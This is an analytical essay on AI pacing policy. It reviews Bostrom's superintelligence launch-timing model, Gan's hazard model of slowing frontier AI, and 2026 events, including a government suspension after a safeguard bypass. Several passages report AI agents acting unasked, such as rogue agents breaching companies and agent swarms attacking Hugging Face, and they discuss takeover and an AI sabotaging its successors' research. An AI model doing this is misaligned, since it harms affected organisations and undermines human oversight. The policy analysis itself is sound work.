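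Enforcement was fast but imprecise. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026), and the public regained access the next day. A government can evidently stop a model that runs on a domestic company's servers, so the scale of such a model can fall, contrary to Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption.

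An adaptive cap also requires a regulator that interprets evidence correctly. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, the finding revealed little about whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dispute shows that a regulator can tighten a cap in response to weak evidence.

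### What a limited trial can find

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They found no method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, and nobody else had reported one by the end of June. Yet the government knew of a narrower bypass within three days of the launch. The testing apparently gave good evidence about the broadest failures but missed this narrower one.

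Project Glasswing can't show how criminals would use Mythos, because Anthropic chose partners it trusted. Even a random sample would rarely include the most dangerous users. If one person in a million would use a system for a serious attack, a test with 10,000 people has about a 1 percent chance of including one of them, while a release to 100 million people would reach about 100 such people. When a test is small, the chance of discovering this kind of harm is almost proportional to the number of people in the test, which is the unfavorable case for beta testing.

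Regulators can partly make up for knowing less than developers with their own expertise and access to models. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee equals what the regulator could achieve using only its own information, so it improves as the regulator learns more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

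Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as relying mainly on liability after harm occurs, but it has since moved toward testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The government had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

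The administration had also asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### The 2023 pause letter in hindsight

Koh and Sanguanmoo end their paper, dated June 2, 2026, by arguing that the 2023 pause letter "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. They add that the time for any policy action may still be some way off.

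The US government restricted Fable 5 ten days later, and Stanciuc reports that rogue AI agents breached companies in the weeks before the August framework. These events weaken the claim that there has been no significant harm, and governments evidently thought it was time to act. But the events don't show that the letter was right. A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended almost three years before them, and would have helped only if people had used it to develop protections that still worked in 2026. Koh and Sanguanmoo's point about learning also holds up well, since nobody could have tested Fable 5's safeguards in 2023.

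Their point about the absence of harm is weaker, for a reason given in their 2024 paper. When harms are rare and extreme, a long period without a disaster can make developers more confident than society should want them to be. At the learning rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster would lower the probability that one is coming from 20 percent to only about 18 percent.

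## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

A regulator who discovers that a technology is harmful can usually limit the damage, but not if the first failure kills everyone. In February 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a model of when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. He had spent much of his career warning that such an AI could wipe out humanity, but under most of the assumptions he tries, the best delay is a few years at most.

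The main reason is that he counts the deaths of people now alive as the harm of delay. He assumes a successful launch would bring medicine that stops aging, so everyone who dies during the delay misses it. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves possible future generations to later work.

In the model, a launch either kills everyone or succeeds. Nobody can withdraw the system or learn from a partial failure, so all safety progress comes from what people learn while waiting to launch.

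### A tolerable risk of 97 percent

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone's death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

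If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can expect otherwise. The threshold for acceptable risk is so high because everyone now alive would also die without superintelligence, only later. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation.

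The tolerable risk depends mostly on how much life a success would add. If people gained only 20 years, it would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Slow distribution of the new medicine matters much less. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year lag before it reached anyone would lower the tolerable risk only from 97 percent to about 96 percent.

### When to stop waiting

People can usually delay a launch instead of choosing between now and never. If safety research is reducing the risk, they may do better to wait, and a simple rule gives the length of the delay.

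Let m be the share of people who die each year and P the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens at time t. The chance that someone alive today lives until the launch and then survives it is

e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate m and raises the second as P falls. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

(yearly fall in P) / (1 − P) > m.

If the risk P falls by a constant fraction g each year, its continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), and the time to launch is when P has dropped to m/(m + r).

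Suppose mortality is 0.8 percent a year, or about 170,000 deaths a day in a population of 8 billion, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year the risk drops by 2 percentage points, which is 2.5 percent of the 80 percent chance of survival. This gain is about three times the mortality, so people should wait. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after about 10 years, when the risk is 7 percent, they should launch.

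If the risk halves every year, the wait is only about 4 years, by which time the risk is close to 1 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year lowers it by about 0.5 percentage points, which is less than that year's mortality, so it is best to launch immediately.

Bostrom's own formula is nearly the same:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

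Here p₀ is the risk today, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom subtracts m₁ because people still die occasionally after the launch. For a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, his answer is 8 months instead of 10 years.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom assumes that it stays constant until the launch, so it has to be 2.5 percent to give people 40 more years on average. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the real number is about 62 million. The death rate of the people now alive starts low and rises as they age. If it starts at 0.8 percent and rises by 0.06 percentage points a year, they still have about 40 years left on average, but the best wait in this example is almost 7 years. His tables therefore overstate the deaths during short delays by a factor of about three.

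In Bostrom's formula, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens as safety research slows. With a starting risk of 95 percent, the formula gives a wait of about 5 years if the risk halves every year, 15.5 years if it falls by 10 percent a year, and 31.4 years if it falls by 1 percent a year. (His table prints 14.3 years for the 1 percent case.) The wait drops to 17 years at 0.1 percent a year and to zero with no progress. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to launch, but when research is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify using up more of people's remaining years.

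### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes how people in the model value their years of life. The table shows the effect of each addition. The waiting times are Bostrom's own figures, and the now-or-never thresholds below the first row follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest tolerable risk, now or never | Wait if risk is 20%, falling 10% a year | 50%, falling 10% | 50%, falling 50% | 80%, falling 1% |
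|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 27.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the tolerable risk. At 3 percent a year, 40 expected years of life are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the tolerable risk falls by more than half. The waits before launch get longer because the centuries after a success count for less, while the loss from an early death is almost as large as before.

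A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch, depending on how good life is afterward. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when life after the launch is no better than now. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life.

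With 3 percent discounting and risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is wrong if the risk is above 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. A person who wants only to reach that life should still choose the route most likely to get them there.

The last row assumes that people are more cautious. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so Bostrom lets each extra year add less value than the one before. He takes the size of this effect from health economics, where estimates imply that doubling a lifespan makes it worth about 1.7 times as much. But those estimates concern ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for lifespans of centuries. If future years were not discounted and life did not get better, this much caution would lower the 97 percent threshold only to 93 percent.

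Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last row, a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year is still about 21 percent at launch, and one that starts at 80 percent and falls by a hundredth each year is still 58 percent.

### Who gains from an early launch

Older and younger people should want different launch dates, which the average doesn't show. Suppose again that the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Under the first version of the formula, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch in about 4 months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years.

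Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off (prioritarianism) would make the best launch date earlier, because old and sick people can't wait for better odds, and poor or miserable people have less to lose. He doesn't calculate how much earlier.

The opposite conclusion follows if a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The old would then gain little from a successful launch, while the young would have the most to lose if it failed. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for being in excellent health. Over two thirds would trade a month or less.

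### Fast development, then a short pause

So far, safety research in the model has been equally productive at every date. Bostrom thinks it will be most productive just after the dangerous system is built and before anyone deploys it widely. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Once they have the system itself, they can probe its behavior under controlled conditions, build oversight into it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. They can do this in a laboratory, without releasing the system.

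He expects the easiest discoveries to come first. One of his scenarios has these stages, and the last column applies them to a risk of 20 percent:

| Time since the system first existed | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | falls slowly |

If the system existed today, Bostrom's best pause in this scenario would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when one stage ends and progress slows. The precise lengths therefore reflect where he drew the stage boundaries, and he has no data on where they would really fall.

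Bostrom's case for fast development comes from comparing these stages with the years before them. If the system is ten years away, the risk is 20 percent, and research on weaker systems reduces that risk by 5 percent a year, the best plan in his model is to launch 3.6 months after the system arrives. But if people could choose how fast to develop it, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

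This result holds even without Bostrom's high early death rate. With the slowly rising death rate used above, about 89 percent of people now alive could expect to be living just after a fast development and a pause, compared with 82 percent on the ten-year schedule. The result does depend on the pause. If a developer builds the system immediately and launches without pausing, the figure is 80 percent, slightly worse than the slow route. It also depends on the early burst of safety progress. If the risk fell by 5 percent a year throughout, the two routes would be almost tied, at 80 and 79 percent.

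It is doubtful that anyone would pause. Bostrom suggests that the easiest pause to arrange is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors. He estimates that lead at a few months, which might cover the first stage but not the second. A longer pause would need government action or an international agreement, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

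The model also assumes that a system in the laboratory is safe until its launch. Bostrom comes closest to relaxing this assumption in a version where the world becomes more dangerous once such systems are possible. If the death rate doubles at that point, the pause for a 20 percent risk shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medicine stopped aging without superintelligence, the pause for a 50 percent starting risk would instead grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years with a discount rate of 3 percent, or to 14.9 years with a rate of 1.5 percent. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than most of the assumptions he examines in detail.

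In his last version, nobody knows how risky the system is, and researchers test it as they make it safer. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time, so the tests can expose a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones. Being able to respond to the results has option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. If progress in the third stage is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The plan is better overall in both cases, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

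### Counting the survival of humanity

The same rule gives much longer waits if the aim is the survival of humanity rather than of particular people. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom calls a minimalist treatment, the risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. Superintelligence would end that danger if it worked. Binder's condition for launching is the one derived above, with this background extinction risk in place of mortality. Gan's model of slowing frontier AI uses the same condition.

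In any given year, humanity is much less likely to go extinct than a given person is to die. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. A developer who cared only about people now alive would follow the mortality rule and launch after 10 years, at a risk of 7 percent, which is about 19 years too early for the survival of the species.

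In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom was willing to accept much longer delays because he counted everyone who might ever live. He showed that even a very long delay to technology can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation. Reducing the risk by one point would therefore justify a delay of 10 million years.

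This calculation assumes that the delay is otherwise safe. With a background risk like Binder's, at 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of extinction risk from other causes. Delays as long as those in "Astronomical Waste" make sense only for a civilization that has dealt with its other dangers.

### Should future people count?

Critics of Bostrom's new paper objected most strongly to its omission of future people. In the online discussion, Oliver Habryka compared the paper's viewpoint to that of someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing others to do so. He argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled the future on a tiny chance of immortality.

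Under the simplest formula, the promise of a long enough life justifies launching even when success is very unlikely. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, the chance of success must be at least 3 percent, but if it would bring a million years, one chance in 25,000 is enough. Discounting future years prevents this, because at 3 percent a year even an endless life is worth less than twice an ordinary one.

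Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral position, and that it is normal and useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

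Caring somewhat about the future lengthens the best wait, but by less than the extremes suggest. The best wait in the illustration above was 10 years. It rises to about 17 years if people value humanity's continued existence as much as the survival of everyone now alive, and to about 34 years if they value it ten times as much.

### Consent and people's other values

Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue belongs in his postponed analysis of extinction.

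The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the calculation resembles what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, though a plausible one. Evidence about how much people care specifically about extinction is mixed. Another participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which respondents asked in the plainest terms did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

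Häggström also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Kulveit similarly objects that in the surgery analogy, a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replies that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that his model could inform whoever decides about AI.

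That answer is reasonable up to a point, but a heart patient risks only their own life, while a launch would impose the risk on 8 billion people. By Bostrom's own reasoning, the young and the old among them should choose launch dates many years apart. No single date is best for everyone, so they would need some way to settle the disagreement besides calculating an average.

### Use in policy debates

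The paper says that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would ignore this and quote the surgery analogy and the slogan about harbors as arguments for speed, then defend only the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible.

Häggström is less forgiving: he calls the restriction to existing people a deniability clause, and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first when the other half may come too late. He particularly fears its effect on Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom he considers already too eager to press ahead. In a 2016 book, Häggström had worried that politicians might take literally an earlier claim of Bostrom's that favored the opposite priority, that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives.

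Some of the paper's wording supports the critics. Habryka noted that it calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. The version on Bostrom's website says it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise individual life expectancy, while the version posted for discussion says only that this is "plausible". The weaker word fits the model better, since the result requires both that superintelligence ends aging and that its risk is low enough, or falling slowly enough, to make a long wait pointless.

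## A model of slowing frontier AI under a risk ceiling and a deadline

Bostrom treats superintelligence as a single launch. In practice, AI companies build a series of increasingly strong models and use each one to help develop the next, so a government could also slow the whole series. People in and around the industry proposed this in the summer and autumn of 2026. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, then modeled what such a slowdown could guarantee and when those guarantees would fail.

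### Proposals to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development. The following week, a forecasting group suggested what the United States could do alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) lists four rules:

- Companies pause all improvement of frontier models and use their computing power, or *compute*, only to serve customers.
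- Companies give minimum shares of compute to customers and to safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
- Companies use a model for AI research only once it is several months old, perhaps nine.
- Independent assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, which has to stay below a cap such as 1 percent a month.

Under the second rule, companies would have to publish their safety research. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work on stronger models, but a company that has to publish its results shares any gains in capability with its competitors. The group liked the risk cap best in principle because it slows companies only when doing so makes them safer, but expected it to be the hardest rule to run well.

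The AI Futures Project wants strict pacing to start by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. In its example, going from that milestone to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap might lower that chance to about 40 percent. The group says it is highly uncertain and that these numbers are only illustrative.

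Competition with China limits how long the United States can wait. The group estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so a halt would slow China as well.

In September, the head of Anthropic also called for slower progress, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked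 computers.

Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He does not want development to stop, but he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He thinks such a delay would have achieved little in 2023, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

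Gan turns these proposals into two promises. A *risk ceiling* limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe. A *development deadline* limits how late AI may reach each level of capability. He sets this limit at 12 months after AI would have reached that level at full speed. The deadline covers every level because a rival could pull ahead at any of them.

### State hazard and step hazard

In the model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total compute doubles every six months. Capability, written F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the AI that beats top experts. A catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its monthly hazard is

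hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

*State hazard*, h(F), is the danger per month of operating a model of capability F, since each month the model has new chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard*, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the properties of a newly trained, stronger model. Speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion for the current model and every later one. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

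Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance therefore corresponds to H = 1.386.

Slowing down makes the lab spend more months at each level, which adds state hazard. The step hazard per month falls, but it lasts proportionately longer, so its total stays the same. Suppose a stretch of progress takes three months, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.06. The cumulative hazard is 3 × 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.12, or an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the same progress takes six months and the cumulative hazard is 6 × 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.18, or a 16 percent chance. In this example, the slower lab is safer only if its safety research cuts the hazard by more than a third on average.

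Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares strict enough to cause a year's delay would raise the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. A year's pause at the beginning would still lower the risk by almost 5 percentage points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels.

This odd result requires step hazard to depend only on how far capability advances. If developers make more mistakes when they rush, the pause could add risk instead. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements could leave a lot of compute unused and lead to a very fast race once they end.

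### The value of a year's pause

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan infers it from the forecasters' estimate that a risk cap would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute does not grow. He then solves for the learning rate at which this pause would lower the risk to 40 percent. At that rate, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

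The calculation has two parts. While the lab waits, it still operates its first model, whose state hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows. Over the year this adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. After the pause, 12 months of extra knowledge leave 35.6 percent of the hazard that lay ahead, so the 1.386 falls to 0.493. The total is

0.018 + 0.493 = 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) ≈ 40 percent.

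The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an input to the model, which provides no evidence for it. The 8.3 percent and every result based on it depend on this input. The forecasters were also describing a cap that would apply throughout development, but Gan assumes it can be treated as one early pause. If the same pause lowered the risk only to 60 percent, each month of research would remove just 3.6 percent.

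Waiting is most valuable in the early months because the first model is almost harmless and nearly all the danger comes later. At the start, a month of waiting adds about 0.002 of cumulative hazard and removes about 0.119. By month 16 of full-speed development, the current model is so dangerous that another month of waiting adds more hazard than it removes. This is the timing condition from Binder's and Bostrom's models, with the current model's hazard replacing background risk or mortality.

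Bostrom recommended developing quickly and pausing late, when researchers have the dangerous system itself to study. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive as it was at the start once capability has risen. Pausing at the start is still best. A late pause is clearly better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. The best time to start the pause is then month 9, and the risk is 27 percent instead of 30. Bostrom assumes the system is harmless until launch, while in Gan's model developing and studying the models is already dangerous.

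### When the two promises conflict

With no safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, so the hazard has to fall by a factor of 57. Only safety knowledge can reduce it that much, and the amount needed is ln(57) ≈ 4.05. Slowing down can't achieve this reduction because state hazard is present even when development stops.

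The next question is how fast a lab can learn. In the model, knowledge grows each month by

0.0861 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5 percent)].

At the usual 5 percent share, the bracket equals 1. With all compute in safety research, the share is 20 times as large, but the bracket is only 2.74 because returns diminish. The fastest possible learning is therefore about 0.236 a month, which halves the hazard every 2.9 months. The minimum time to meet the ceiling is

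4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, the 18 of full-speed development plus 12 of delay. If safety research is only *a* times as productive as assumed, the minimum time is 17.2/*a* months, which exceeds 30 when *a* is below 0.57. No schedule can then meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. The true threshold for *a* is probably somewhat higher, since this calculation leaves no compute for developing the final model.

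The margin is thin. If the ceiling were 1 percent per company, as in the forecasters' example, the same arithmetic would give a minimum of 19.3 months and a limit of 0.64. If a year's pause lowered the risk to 60 percent instead of 40, refitting the model would raise the minimum to more than 31 months under the original ceiling. It would then be impossible to keep both promises, even if every chip were used for safety research.

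Some forecasters think safety research is much less productive than the model assumes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, Gan's minimum would be 69 months, or nearly six years.

### Learning first, then developing on the old schedule

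Gan also looks for a plan that keeps both promises. In *learn-then-replay*, the lab stops development for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research, and every level of capability arrives exactly a year later than originally scheduled.

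This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 units of knowledge and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is just enough to bring the combined final state and step hazards under the ceiling. The plan's risk of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for the fitted full-speed path. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the plan's risk is 2 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed productivity, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor rule one out.

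Customers receive nothing for 30 months. By Gan's measure, which counts both the amount of service and the quality of the models, this is a loss of 13 percent of service value over five years. The loss is small because service value grows so quickly that the first two years account for only 7 percent of the five-year total. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the loss rises to 43 percent.

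If a regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, the lab can learn for 7.5 months and then give 39 percent of its compute to customers. This version reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent but raises the risk from 2 to 8 percent. Gan doesn't convert risk and services into a common unit, so his model can't show which version is better. It also omits the lives that Bostrom counts as the harm of delay.

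I would add a practical doubt about money.

 

The plan needs compute to keep quadrupling every year while the lab has no paying customers, and the model takes that growth as given.

A lab can also make AI safer without delaying it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same hazard model to ask whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18 months, and the lab uses more of the compute for safety early on, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. If the lab also slows capability research while customers give up the same amount of services, the risk falls by less than one more percentage point in each case.

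That comparison assumes capability research uses half of all compute. If its share is above about 64 percent, taking compute from capability research becomes the cheaper choice. According to Gan, one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

### Learning without dedicated compute

The first ½ in the model's learning formula includes learning from deployment. Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and gives studying deployed models as an example. A lab that pauses development and uses all its compute to serve customers therefore still learns at half the usual speed.

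But this half doesn't depend on how much people use the models, and it continues at full strength during learn-then-replay, when the lab serves no customers. State hazard doesn't depend on the number of users either. The model therefore treats all safety knowledge as learning by waiting, so a lab that withholds its models from the public loses none of it.

If the first ½ instead disappeared whenever the lab had no customers, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be 0.85 times as productive as assumed, up from 0.69. The true figure could be between these two, since a lab also learns from using its models internally.

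### A ceiling can leave most of the risk

A ceiling limits the hazard in each month, but the risk accumulates over time. Thirty months at the ceiling of 0.0492 would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A company that only wanted to comply might continue at full speed until its hazard reached the ceiling, in about month 13, and then slow down just enough to stay there.

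Gan compares this behavior with the other proposed rules. He adjusts each rule to cause up to a year of delay, except the last one in the table, which causes none. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in both columns.

| Rule | Risk if safety research is as productive as assumed | Risk if it is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16 percent | 60 percent |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20 percent | 54 percent |
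| Pause, with research and safety compute moved to customers | 63 percent | 69 percent |
| Risk ceiling, with the least slowing that complies | 65 percent | over 99 percent |
| Only older models used for AI research | 68 percent | 87 percent |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | 46 percent | 68 percent |

The risk ceiling does badly because the company does little extra safety research before month 13 and then spends a long time with dangerous models. When safety research is weak, the long wait adds more danger than the knowledge removes.

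The AI Futures Project expected the opposite ranking in August. It argued that fixed compute shares provide most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, whereas time with stronger AI is more valuable because it can help with safety research. When Gan lets the productivity of safety research triple as capability rises, the ceiling does slightly better than compute shares, with a risk of 10 percent compared with 12 percent. The choice between these rules therefore depends on how much stronger models improve safety research, which is also unmeasured.

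### The rival outside the model

Gan models the rival only as a 12-month deadline. If the United States could delay by at most six months under the same risk ceiling, safety research would have to be at least 0.72 times as productive as assumed for any plan to work, and at least 0.91 times as productive for learn-then-replay to work.

The length of the lead may also depend on the policy. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing to superhuman AI could give it to China almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead. China could respond by regulating its own companies or by speeding up, and a model with a fixed deadline doesn't account for either response.

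In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

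### Measuring and enforcing the limits

The model assumes that labs obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. By late November, the forecasters who had proposed the risk cap doubted that assessors could do so. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them to approve. He compares the approach to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

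Gan's numbers support the comparison. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, and the monthly hazard passes the ceiling only about five months before the end. An assessor who recognized the danger a few months late would miss most of the chance to prevent it.

Auditors can check compute more easily than hazard. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and devote at most 15 percent of it to capability research from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

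Amodei's November essay favors a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later with the 60-to-90-day wait, and about four weeks later with the 14-day wait. In Gan's table, this kind of rule reduces risk the least, because it adds time late in development, when models are most dangerous. But Gan leaves out one of its main advantages, that it delays the point at which an AI could sabotage the research that produces its successor.

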